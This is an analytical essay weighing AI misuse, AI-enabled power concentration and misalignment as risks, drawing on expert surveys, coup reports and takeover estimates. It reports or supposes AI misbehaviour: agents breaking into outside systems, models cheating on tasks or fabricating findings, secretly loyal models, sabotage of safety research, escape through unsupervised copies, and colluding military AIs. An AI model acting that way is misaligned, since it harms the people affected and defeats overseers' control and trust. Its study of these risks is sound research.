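The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes stronger effects in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found (summarised in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*). Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, although planning comes before the stage where most of the Massachusetts participants failed. The institute also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks,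 and that models gave more help with failed experiments than people with doctorates did.

All of these trials recruited beginners, who may not be the people to worry about most. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask sharper questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues saw no sign that prior experience changed the effect, but hardly any of their participants had much experience. Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates for the 2026 system card of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The biologists wrote considerably better plans with AI than with the internet alone, but the assessors thought none of the plans were fully workable.

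AI therefore seems to make up for a lack of knowledge and planning, at least on paper. The evidence that it makes up for a lack of practical skill is weaker and comes mostly from models that are now more than a year old. Repeating the Massachusetts trial with models from late 2026 would provide much better evidence on the misuse claim than any further test on a computer.

### AI in cyberattacks

A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so AI can do more of it. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude also overstated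 its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its work. In August 2025, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them.

A state's hackers are presumably skilled already, so AI gave them labour rather than skill. The criminal may have gained skill as well. It is unclear how much AI helps attackers at each level of ability. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes this as a significant gap in knowledge, especially for people below expert level. RAND ran a randomised trial on the question for the AI Security Institute, with 157 participants, between September 2025 and January 2026.

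Neither of the campaigns that Anthropic reported came close to causing mass harm. Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, had more potential to do so. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026) reported that the language's maintainers had released urgent fixes on 21 October. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws got out early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before administrators installed the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

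The feared mass attacks had not appeared by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) described successful attacks on decoy servers, which a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but no mass exploitation. Only five days had passed, however, and a careful intruder would avoid notice. Even so, AI had helped defenders find the flaws first, and the dangerous period came from the leak and the time it takes to update millions of websites.

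### Attackers, defenders and time

Barak argues that this kind of contest probably favours defenders in the long run. Much software is insecure because companies earn money from new features and bear little of the cost of a break-in. If AI makes programming almost free, companies no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing security flaws. AI may eventually make it possible to prove mathematically that large, widely used programs are free of certain faults. It can also do tedious security work, such as installing updates and watching networks at night, that hospitals and city halls cannot afford to pay people to do.

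Barak concedes that attackers may adopt AI earlier, so new kinds of attack could succeed in the short run. This matters for the misuse claim because that claim is about present and near-term systems. A criminal can switch to a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find the money, get approval and make sure that an update won't break its equipment. Someone can therefore agree with Barak about the long run and still expect several bad years first. If both are right, the danger from cyber misuse would peak early and then decline, which fits the staged view.

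Barak is less sure about biology. Lack of information is perhaps a bigger obstacle to making biological weapons than other weapons that could cause mass death, since many people may be able to get the materials and equipment. Defences include early detection of new viruses, rapid vaccines, protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. But a software company can send a fix to every customer at once, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to people one by one. AI could speed up vaccine design but leave most of the manufacturing and vaccination as slow as before.

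Barak also argues more generally that if intelligence grows with computing power, and well-meaning people control most of the computing power, they should be able to foresee attackers' strategies and find countermeasures that attackers have not thought of. This advantage helps most where the main difficulty is working out what to do. It helps less where the defence has to be built and distributed, or where the person under attack has no access to that computing power.

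### What present AI cannot do by itself

The remaining premise, that present AI cannot take or hold power, is well supported. AI agents can cause serious trouble unprompted, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, but stealing data or access falls far short of taking power. To stay in control, an AI system would still need people to run power stations, repair data centres and make chips.

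Barak adds that today's models don't appear to seek control. Barak calls their misalignment "bounded", meaning that their failures are related to the task they were given. A model may cheat or break an obvious rule to finish a task, but models don't generally pretend to do what they were asked while secretly working towards an unrelated goal. Barak doesn't think this is because they are unable to plan, and cites an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with a chain of reasoning whose summary alone ran to more than 45,000 words. Such scheming might still emerge in stronger systems, and testing for it becomes harder as models get better at recognising tests.

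However, the premise supports the misuse claim only in part. It lowers the risk of AI takeover but not the risk of power concentration, because people who seize power with the help of AI do not need the AI to hold power for them. Ranking misuse above both of the other risks also requires the premise that near-term AI is not yet enough to let a small group take lasting control. Forethought's view that its three routes to a coup require systems far more capable than those of April 2025 gives some support for this, but models have improved a lot since then.

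A misalignment catastrophe also doesn't have to be a takeover. An AI that disabled a national power grid while pursuing a badly chosen goal could kill many people before being switched off. The premise gives no evidence about how likely that is.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The most direct comparison of the three risks comes from a survey by Saeri and colleagues, which used the Delphi method. Experts rate the risks anonymously, see everyone else's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own ratings. The survey ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. For each of the 24 risks in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

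They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. With "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts. The averages for the chance of a catastrophe were these:

| Risk in the survey | Experts in the field | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
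| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |

Misuse ranks above power concentration and misalignment in both scenarios. It also came first when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, with 26.8 per cent choosing weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralization was second, at 23.5 per cent.

Misuse's lead over power centralization is small compared with the uncertainty. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 15.1 to 27.5 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for power centralization, so they mostly overlap. Treating the two groups of experts as independent gives a rough interval for the difference between their estimates, from 6 points in favour of power centralization to 12 points in favour of misuse. A different sample of experts could easily have reversed the order. With pragmatic mitigations, the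 gap is one point.

Applying the formula for weight to the experts' business-as-usual figures, misuse accounts for about 38 per cent of the catastrophes from these three risks, power centralization for 32 per cent and misalignment for 30 per cent. The three risks are therefore similar in size by the experts' figures, whereas misuse accounted for 77 per cent in stage A of the invented example.

The survey's categories also don't closely match the three risks. It defined power centralization as AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. A few technology companies could fit that definition by becoming extremely rich, without controlling any state. The 18 per cent therefore probably overstates the chance that a small group gains lasting, unaccountable control, which would make misuse's true lead larger.

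But the misuse category is also broad. It includes autonomous weapons and any use of AI-enabled weapons for mass harm, so it covers wars between states as well as attacks by terrorists and criminals. Another category, "dangerous capabilities", had the highest figure in the survey, at 21.5 per cent. It covers harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, and nobody can tell how much of that figure is due to each.

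The definition of "catastrophic" probably favours misuse, because cyberattacks can reach its financial threshold of $100 billion more easily than most dangers can. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because damage from some of the risks already exceeded $10 billion a year. They also warn that the thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change. Even with mitigations, the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, including the risk of AI working less well for some groups of people than for others. This suggests that the thresholds were still low, or that the experts were unwilling to give very small numbers.

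Another problem with comparing the rows of the table is that the three figures come from partly different groups of experts, and each group may be more worried about its own field than other people would be. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more concerned to begin with.

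Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite a range of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, and even the top of that range is one-sixtieth of the surveyed experts' 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. Much of the gap must come from the tournaments' stricter threshold of 800 million deaths. A question on a forecasting platform used a threshold closer to the survey's, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, and the predictions were within a factor of ten of the experts' answers.

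The tournament forecasts show how much the claim that misuse is the largest risk depends on what counts as a catastrophe, though they do not show which of the three risks is largest. Attacks that cost $100 billion are much more plausible by 2030 than attacks that kill a tenth of humanity. A stricter threshold would exclude many of the cyberattacks that help put misuse first, and if permanent loss were counted, misuse might no longer rank first.

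The survey therefore supports the claim that misuse is slightly ahead, but not that it dominates. It is also a year old. Since then, models have got better at biology and at finding software flaws, which suggests more risk from misuse, and AI agents have broken into outside systems on their own, which suggests more from misalignment. It is hard to say which would have changed the experts' views more.

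### Why the danger need not shrink as AI improves

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Barak thinks the risk of being watched deters misuse more than refusals do. A North Korean intelligence officer loses little if an American model refuses a request, but has a reason to avoid the model if the request could expose the whole plan.

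None of this applies to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers that make it work. Anyone with suitable computers can run it in private and remove its safeguards with modest further training. The developer cannot withdraw the model once other people have copies.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. At first, therefore, only a few companies have each dangerous capability, and they can control who uses it. Some months later open models have it too, and those controls no longer matter much. If stronger closed models make new kinds of attack possible every year, open models make the previous year's kinds available to a growing number of people. By the time a company has a superhuman system in its data centre, thousands of people could have private copies of something only slightly weaker. Misuse could then be more dangerous than it is today,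 even if misalignment had become the greater worry.

The way developers judge new releases may add to this. When the AI company Reflection assessed the biological risk of its model Beam, it wanted to know how much Beam would increase that risk. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how much Beam and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped novices. The trial had no laboratory component, and its results were not statistically significant.

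It is reasonable to ask how much danger a release adds, but if every developer compares its model with the latest rival, the baseline rises with each release. Many small increases in danger can then add up to a large one that nobody assessed as a whole. Trials with few participants make this more likely because they tend to miss small differences.

Barak concludes that restrictions on what models will answer about biological weapons can only "buy time" for stronger defences. On that view, misuse risk in later stages depends on whether governments can set up DNA screening, early warning and vaccine production before open models can do what the best closed model does now. Open models take only months to catch up, while governments have usually taken several years to set up such defences. But unlike a model's refusals, a working screening system still protects people after the model's weights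 are public.

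## Whether power concentration is the largest risk during the transition

DNA screening and vaccine stockpiles help protect a country from attackers outside its institutions, but not from a president, a general or the head of an AI company who uses AI to take over from within. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar say they think these are the people most likely to try. They think the most plausible plotter starts out wanting only somewhat more power, without a plan to seize a country.

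The argument that power concentration is most dangerous during the transition starts from rulers' dependence on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI that can do their jobs removes this check on power. At about the same time, a few people may have exclusive access to the strongest AI, while laws and courts are still designed for a world in which humans carry out every order. Society may eventually build new checks, so the danger would be greatest after the old check has gone and before new ones are in place.

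### Why rulers have needed other people

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky describes the problem from the dictator's side in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). A regime needs censors, police officers, intelligence analysts and bureaucrats, and any of them may steal, leak or plot. The most capable are the most dangerous, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to stage a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to choose loyal people over talented ones, and have governed badly as a result.

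In a democracy, the same dependence protects the public. One of Forethought's examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when US President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey. A third official carried out the order, but their refusal showed the country what Nixon was doing. Soldiers have also often refused to help with coups, which are very rare in mature democracies.

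The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that needing so many willing people limits how extreme a project can be. With enough AI, a small group could do things most people would find abhorrent, without having to persuade them to help.

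Forethought estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of its AI, each working day and night. This assumes that the company has computers capable of about 10²³ operations a second and that AI uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. The estimate is so wide because figures for the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Even 1 million copies would be more than seven times the Manhattan Project's workforce.

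Ordinary people would also lose bargaining power. Hadshar points out that a government can lock people up but can't confiscate their ability to work. It also now has a selfish reason to look after them, because healthy, contented people produce more and pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of the government's revenue, that reason would disappear. People could still vote, but they could no longer pressure the government by withholding their labour.

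Gunitsky is less sure that a dictator can escape dependence on others. In an article for *Foreign Affairs*, Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier write that AI could help an autocrat watch subordinates, for instance by noticing a change in a local official's spending, or could replace them. But Gunitsky introduces the article with a fable by Stanisław Lem, in which a king merges with his whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him, and then his own dreams start to conspire. A ruler who replaces the police with AI still depends on that AI working as intended, and on the people who train and repair it. At least early in the transition, an AI supplier might have more power over the ruler than any general did.

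### Three ways to do without supporters

Forethought's first mechanism is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. Robot soldiers are the most alarming version, but the civil service could change sooner. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems will take over work throughout the executive branch. The president insists that they put presidential orders first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and journalists protest, but the courts allow it. The president can then use the systems to monitor and censor opponents and to look for pretexts to prosecute them.

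Power could become concentrated without any plot. Leaders find obedient AI systems useful, and because leaders have legitimate authority, developers cannot simply train AI to ignore them. It is also hard to specify what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what the law is. A war or a pandemic would leave less time to settle such questions. After a coup, strikes would have little effect because AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could even replace the people who had helped with the coup with AI.

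The second mechanism is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could replace human researchers with AI systems that obey only the head. These systems would build the next generation to appear law-abiding while secretly serving the same person, and later generations would do the same. Eventually the government and the army would buy the company's products. A secretly loyal system would be more dangerous than one with an ordinary backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour only in response to a few chosen inputs. The loyal system would look for ways to help its master even in situations that nobody had foreseen.

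When Forethought published the report in April 2025, researchers had already trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Planting hidden aims in a prominent model would also have taken a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed. Automated research removes that second obstacle. Detection may improve too, since auditors can test a model on vast numbers of inputs and study its internal activity. Davidson and colleagues worry most about auditors who have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting or cannot see its training data.

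The third mechanism is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer companies to stay at the frontier as costs rise, and governments might merge the remaining projects for security. Within a company, many employees now use models with few safety restrictions because their research requires it. Once AI does that research, only the most senior people may have a reason to use the best systems, and they could demand to use them without monitoring.

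Some trends work against power concentration. According to the report, the cost of developing a frontier model rises about 2.5-fold a year, but the computing power needed to match a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. More than twenty groups have trained very expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. Open-weight models also make exclusive access harder to maintain, although they make misuse harder to control.

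The mechanisms strengthen one another. A head of state with an exclusive AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal AI systems into the army, and which existing systems would obey an illegal order. The plotters wouldn't need to control every unit. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the other forces didn't intervene.

The report makes a good case that AI would make an attempted coup more likely to succeed. It doesn't say how many leaders would attempt one, and it gives no overall probability. As with misuse, better odds of success might also lead to more attempts.

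### How long a few people could stay ahead

At present, no company has the best AI to itself for long. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another. At the usual pace of progress, a lead of that size gives a company somewhat better products but is unlikely to let it overpower a state.

A lead of a few months could matter much more once AI automates AI research. Forethought's report cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. In that case, a company four months ahead would have a lead like that of the first ChatGPT over GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely keep to a topic. The estimate also implies a 60 per cent chance of slower progress, which would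 make it easier for competitors to keep up.

According to Cotra, other people would find it hard to defend themselves against a company with such a lead because people increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, for example to find software flaws before attackers do or to detect subtle fraud at high volume. A parliament or rival company with much weaker systems might not even notice an attack.

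Institutions are also slow to adapt. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak notes that laws restraining governments were not written for AI that can identify anonymous people or automatically make important decisions about millions of citizens. Legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive, so they may be unable to check an executive that uses AI to act much faster than they can.

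The American AI safety agreement of 29 September 2026 shows how limited formal oversight still is. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, a critical commentary, points out that the companies' "morally binding" commitment left audits to their own boards. No public authority would receive the reports or could punish a company. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These auditors would offer some protection against secret loyalties if they tested for such loyalties and could inspect the training data. But the scheme is voluntary, and it does little to restrain a head of government.

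### An estimate of 23 per cent

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. This is one author's estimate, and it assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what those controlling them intend.

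Most of this risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve one add up to roughly 12 to 15 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for routes that involve only the leader of an AI company. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and an elected head of government joining forces with a leading AI company.

The author's figure for company leaders is lower mainly because their own government can notice the threat and stop them, while a president already commands the army and the police. A company's disadvantage would shrink if the government came to rely on the company's AI. In a scenario by 80,000 Hours, a council overseeing AI development uses analysis and security systems supplied by one of the companies it is supposed to control. The systems subtly favour the company, and less advanced models can't detect the bias.

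The 23 per cent figure combines the author's gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are gut estimates about narrower questions. Breaking a large guess into smaller ones can expose inconsistencies and lets critics see which step they disagree with, but it doesn't add data, and there are no past AI-enabled takeovers to check the result against. The author also gives wide ranges.

The outcome is narrower than power concentration as defined here. It excludes a dictator who takes lasting control of one country and a ruling party with 200 people at the top. The estimate also covers the eventual outcome rather than a particular stage, so it can't show that the yearly risk is highest while AI is replacing human labour. It isn't comparable with the 18 per cent that Saeri and colleagues' experts gave for power centralization, because that figure covered only the years to 2030 and a much milder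 outcome.

### Comparing the estimate with the risk from misalignment

Someone might set the 23 per cent beside an estimate that misaligned AI has a 15 per cent chance of taking control, and conclude that power concentration is the larger risk. The comparison would be wrong if the 15 per cent covered all possible futures, because the 23 per cent applies only to futures with superintelligence and solved alignment. To put them on the same footing, one has to multiply the 23 per cent by the chance that both conditions hold:

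chance of superintelligence × chance of solved alignment, given superintelligence × 23%

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century and that, if it does, people have a 60 per cent chance of solving alignment. The result is 0.8 × 0.6 × 23 per cent, or about 11 per cent, which is less than 15 per cent.

This calculation leaves out takeovers in the other 52 per cent of futures. A small group might gain permanent control with weaker AI, or with systems that were only partly aligned. If that happened in one in twenty of those futures, it would add 2.6 percentage points, bringing the total to about 14 per cent. Such takeovers probably add little where alignment fails badly, because the group's own systems might then take power from it.

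The ranking depends heavily on the chance of solving alignment. The next table assumes that superintelligence arrives and that a small group takes control in 23 per cent of the futures where alignment succeeds. It also assumes that AI takes control in half of the futures where alignment fails, but that figure is invented.

| Chance of solved alignment | Small group takes control | AI takes control |
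|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 35% |
| 50% | 12% | 25% |
| 70% | 16% | 15% |
| 90% | 21% | 5% |

With these numbers, power concentration is the larger risk only when the chance of solving alignment is above about 68 per cent. Better alignment makes a human takeover more likely, because it gives would-be dictators AI that does what they intend. The total risk still falls, from about 37 per cent when the chance of solving alignment is 50 per cent to about 26 per cent when it is 90 per cent. Progress on alignment is therefore worth having even if nobody tries to prevent coups, but the higher risk of a human takeover offsets some of the benefit.

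The arguments above concern superintelligence, but the claim about power concentration concerns an earlier stage. Power concentration can be the largest risk during the transition only if AI becomes good enough to replace officials and soldiers while it still obeys people. That is plausible if systems near human level are easier to align and supervise than superhuman ones. If they are not, an army that has replaced its soldiers with AI faces the risks of power concentration and misalignment at the same time. Cotra describes how misaligned systems running the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate against both governments, even if the systems had different goals.

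### Why the danger might fall afterwards

If the risk of power concentration peaks during the transition, it must fall afterwards. It could fall because safeguards work well enough that nobody can seize power, or because somebody has already seized it permanently.

Some definitions of extreme power concentration include permanence. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* applies the term only when a few people disempower the majority in an entrenched, self-reinforcing way. AI could make such rule much more durable than past dictatorships. Davidson and colleagues suggest that coup leaders could use AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. Outsiders might still intervene if the leaders controlled only one state, but if that state led the world in AI, its new rulers might go on to dominate the others.

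A graph of the risk of a permanent takeover over time could slope downward even if society isn't getting safer, because the takeover may already have happened. Suppose the hazard rate is 3 per cent a year for ten years. Seen from the start, the chance that the takeover happens in the first year is 3 per cent, but the chance that it happens in the tenth is only about 2.3 per cent, because there is a 24 per cent chance that someone has taken control before then. A society that is still free in the tenth year faces the same 3 per cent hazard as before. If someone has already taken control, most of the loss is still to come, even though there is no further risk of a takeover.

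A free society becomes safer only if the hazard rate falls. Davidson and colleagues believe countermeasures could make the risk very low. They want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers and to ensure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They also want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. A determined leader could remove many of these measures, but would struggle to remove some of them alone, such as terms of service that a supplier enforces technically.

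Barak thinks that relying on AI soldiers to refuse illegal orders is doomed to fail, although reliable refusals would restore the check that human soldiers used to provide. A human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, whereas a model on a classified network has little information beyond what its users give it, and may not detect that its task is part of a power grab. Armed forces will also demand models that seldom refuse. And Barak doesn't want AI companies to give their systems the autonomy to overrule a government, even for good reasons.

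Barak would rather use AI to help people oversee governments. An AI inspector can read every document in an archive, so officials can't hide wrongdoing by burying it in paperwork. People can also erase the inspector's memory afterwards, which makes it safer to show it secrets. Such inspections could expose preparations for a coup while courts and soldiers could still act, but they wouldn't stop an army that was already obeying a dictator.

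Only part of the danger is temporary. Rivals can catch up with a leading company, and parliaments can eventually pass new laws. But if AI permanently takes over the work of soldiers and officials, rulers will no longer need many people to cooperate with them. New safeguards would have to keep working for as long as AI did that work. Unless they are very reliable, the danger may settle well above today's level.

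### Concentration that has already begun

Some forms of power concentration are visible well before AI has replaced most workers. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote*, reports that Anthropic's plan for its public share offering gave its seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of ordinary shareholders' voting power through a single share. Anthropic then raised nearly $94 billion by selling shares in November, according to Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 27* (2026), a bulletin on corporate power. The founders can therefore outvote the new investors in one of the leading AI companies.

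Access to the strongest models is unequal too. Companies use new systems internally for months before releasing them, and they now hold some back to prevent misuse. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still hadn't released it when Forethought finished its report the following April. At the United Nations in September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that power was moving from governments to a handful of companies and individuals (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

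None of this is yet lasting, unaccountable control. Anthropic's founders can outvote other shareholders, but they are still subject to laws passed by Congress. The company also depends on its suppliers, with $265.6 billion in fixed payments for computing listed in the same filing. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's income. Hadshar would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range, if AI stayed permanently at its present level.

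Early concentration may still decide who is in a position to take power later. Today a billionaire cannot easily turn money into a large, capable organisation, because people have particular skills, dislike some kinds of work and become harder to coordinate as their numbers grow. Hadshar expects that with advanced AI, the rich could buy more computing power and run more copies of an AI. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that automation also concentrates wealth because capital ownership is far more unequal than people's ability to work. Those who own the AI companies and their equipment before the transition could therefore gain the most from it.

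The stage in which power concentration is the main risk may have no clear beginning, because wealth and influence can shift without an event that can be dated, such as a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without anybody seizing it.

### Whether elections can correct the imbalance

Barak worries much less about concentrated wealth than about the loss of democracy. He argues that if a country remained democratic, AI couldn't permanently divide it into upper and lower classes, as some people fear it will by making human labour worthless. Few American politicians in either party truly believe that markets should always be left alone, and dislike of AI is one of the rare issues that unite both parties' voters. If AI impoverished most voters, the government would have to respond.

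History gives this view some support. *How to Contain the Oligarchs* (Lingelbach and Rodríguez Guerra, 2026) finds that democracies from ancient Greece to New Deal America limited the power of the rich. But those states needed their citizens as workers and soldiers. A government that no longer needed them would have less to fear from their anger, so these precedents are better evidence about the start of the transition than about its end.

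The American elections of November 2026 gave limited evidence that voters can still push politicians to confront large companies, though not that the politicians will succeed. Critical Takes reports the view of Emily DiVito, of the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, that all the winning Democrats had committed to making life more affordable, which means challenging monopolies over consumer prices. But the party's leadership has long-standing ties to Wall Street and Silicon Valley, and it hasn't yet had a chance to pass anything.

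AI can also strengthen citizens. Page's *AI and democracy* (2026) describes how cheap AI agents could check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. Feldstein's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) finds that AI lets authoritarian leaders repress people faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. These benefits depend on the public having AI nearly as good as the government's, so they would be much smaller if a few people had a lead of several years.

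Rapid AI progress is also a problem for elections. Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years. If AI progress became nine times faster and stayed that way, each two-year term would bring as much progress as 18 years at the recent rate. Voters might be choosing between policies designed for conditions that no longer existed. The 80,000 Hours profile adds that powerful people could use AI to spread confusion and keep the public from recognising what was happening until it was too late to organise.

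Barak accepts that democracy might not survive, and mentions a government whose AI officials would never leak, resign or expose wrongdoing when told to pursue its opponents. Voters can correct an unequal distribution of wealth through elections but can't remove a ruler who has stopped holding them, which is a reason to rank a seizure of government above inequality alone. That ranking fits the newsletter estimate, in which heads of government account for most of the risk. For the same reason, Barak wants legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI, so that they can watch the executive while it still has to answer to them.

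## Whether misalignment is the largest risk from superhuman AI

According to the misalignment claim, the greatest danger from superhuman AI is that it won't do what its operators intend. This would be a problem both for a president who replaces soldiers with AI and for a parliament that uses AI to watch the president. For the claim to be true, the risk from misalignment must rise steeply with capability, then stay above the risks from misuse and power concentration once AI has passed human level. There is better evidence that the risk rises steeply than that it stays the largest of the three.

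### Three reasons for a steep rise

Redwood Research's three reasons for a rising risk come from its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, who set them out in April 2025. One is that AI becomes more likely to be seriously misaligned, meaning that it strategically deceives its developers and works against them, and they neither notice the behaviour nor train it out. This is easier when a model's reasoning is hidden, and future models may pass their reasoning from step to step as numbers ("neuralese") instead of words that people can read. Greenblatt also expects companies to rely more on reinforcement learning over long tasks, which rewards a model for results and can also reward cheating.

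Companies will also give more capable AI more freedom to act. When Greenblatt wrote, people closely checked AI's work wherever mistakes would do serious damage, mainly because models weren't good enough to be worth using without those checks. Once they are, running them unsupervised on a massive scale will be very productive.

Finally, more capable AI would be better at gaining power. While doing its assigned work, it could slowly weaken a company's computer security or sabotage safety research. It could also escape control, for instance by running unsupervised copies of itself. Taking over the world would be harder still, because the AI would have to outcompete humanity, which would be difficult even if a reckless company made escape easy.

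These reasons reinforce one another. In simplified terms, the risk is the chance that a system is seriously misaligned, multiplied by the chance that it gets an opportunity to act, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If each of these grows by a factor of 4.6, the risk grows about a hundredfold. Greenblatt therefore expects the risk to rise rapidly around when AI can replace a large part of human mental work.

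### How much risk at each level

Greenblatt's guesses for AI whose developers take no focused countermeasures were these:

| Level of AI | Risk, as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| AI R&D multiplier of 3 | 0.25% |
| AI R&D multiplier of 10 | 5% |
| Just able to automate AI research fully | 25% |

"Equivalent" means Greenblatt would consider the risk, including lesser harms, about as bad as the stated chance of a takeover. "No focused countermeasures" means the company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment but still takes measures that are useful for other reasons. Greenblatt calls the numbers very uncertain and expects them to depend heavily on how the systems turn out.

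Between the first two levels, the multiplier grows a little more than threefold while the risk grows twentyfold. In percentage points, about four-fifths of the increase comes between a multiplier of 10 and full automation. After that the risk can at most quadruple, because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. On these guesses, much of the risk is already present by the time AI can do the work of human AI researchers, before superintelligence. This is earlier than the staged view suggests, in the period when power concentration is supposed to be the main risk.

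Greenblatt also expects serious misalignment to become plausible (a chance above 5 per cent) well before the overall risk is as bad as a 3 per cent chance of takeover. If so, researchers could find signs of scheming in models that are still too weak, or too closely supervised, to achieve much by it. This is less likely if models continue to reason in readable words, because serious misalignment might then become plausible only in systems that are already very capable. Greenblatt still thinks such futures are much safer overall.

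In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at around 35 or 40 per cent. This isn't a simple revision of the 25 per cent, because it allows for whatever countermeasures companies take, which should lower the figure, but also covers the years after full automation, which Greenblatt expects around 2030 or 2031. Greenblatt has become more hopeful about some countermeasures. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Greenblatt thinks basic methods of using AI to help people supervise AI have worked better than expected, though researchers have put less effort into them than Greenblatt had hoped.

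### Whether the danger peaks and then falls

The risk from misalignment could peak when AI is mildly or moderately superhuman and then decline. The argument for a peak relies on the idea of a safety tax, the extra investment needed to keep a technology safe at a given level of power.

For early AGI the tax is low, because a system about as clever as a person has few ways to threaten humanity. It would struggle to build an independent base of power. A criminal gang run by AI might lose out to human criminals who use AI. To set up its own research laboratory, it would need enormous computing power and have to keep a large organisation secret. It might instead hide inside a leading AI company and use its resources, but the company could look for it and would control the machines it ran on.

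The tax may also be low for strong superintelligence. The first superhuman systems might be safe only with elaborate safeguards and constant oversight, but later research should find ways to build systems whose thinking is inherently safe. Moderately superhuman AI would already have done much of that research, and developers would have had a lot of practice, since those systems would be dangerous enough to force them to learn. A completely new kind of AI could make some of this knowledge obsolete, though habits of careful testing should still help.

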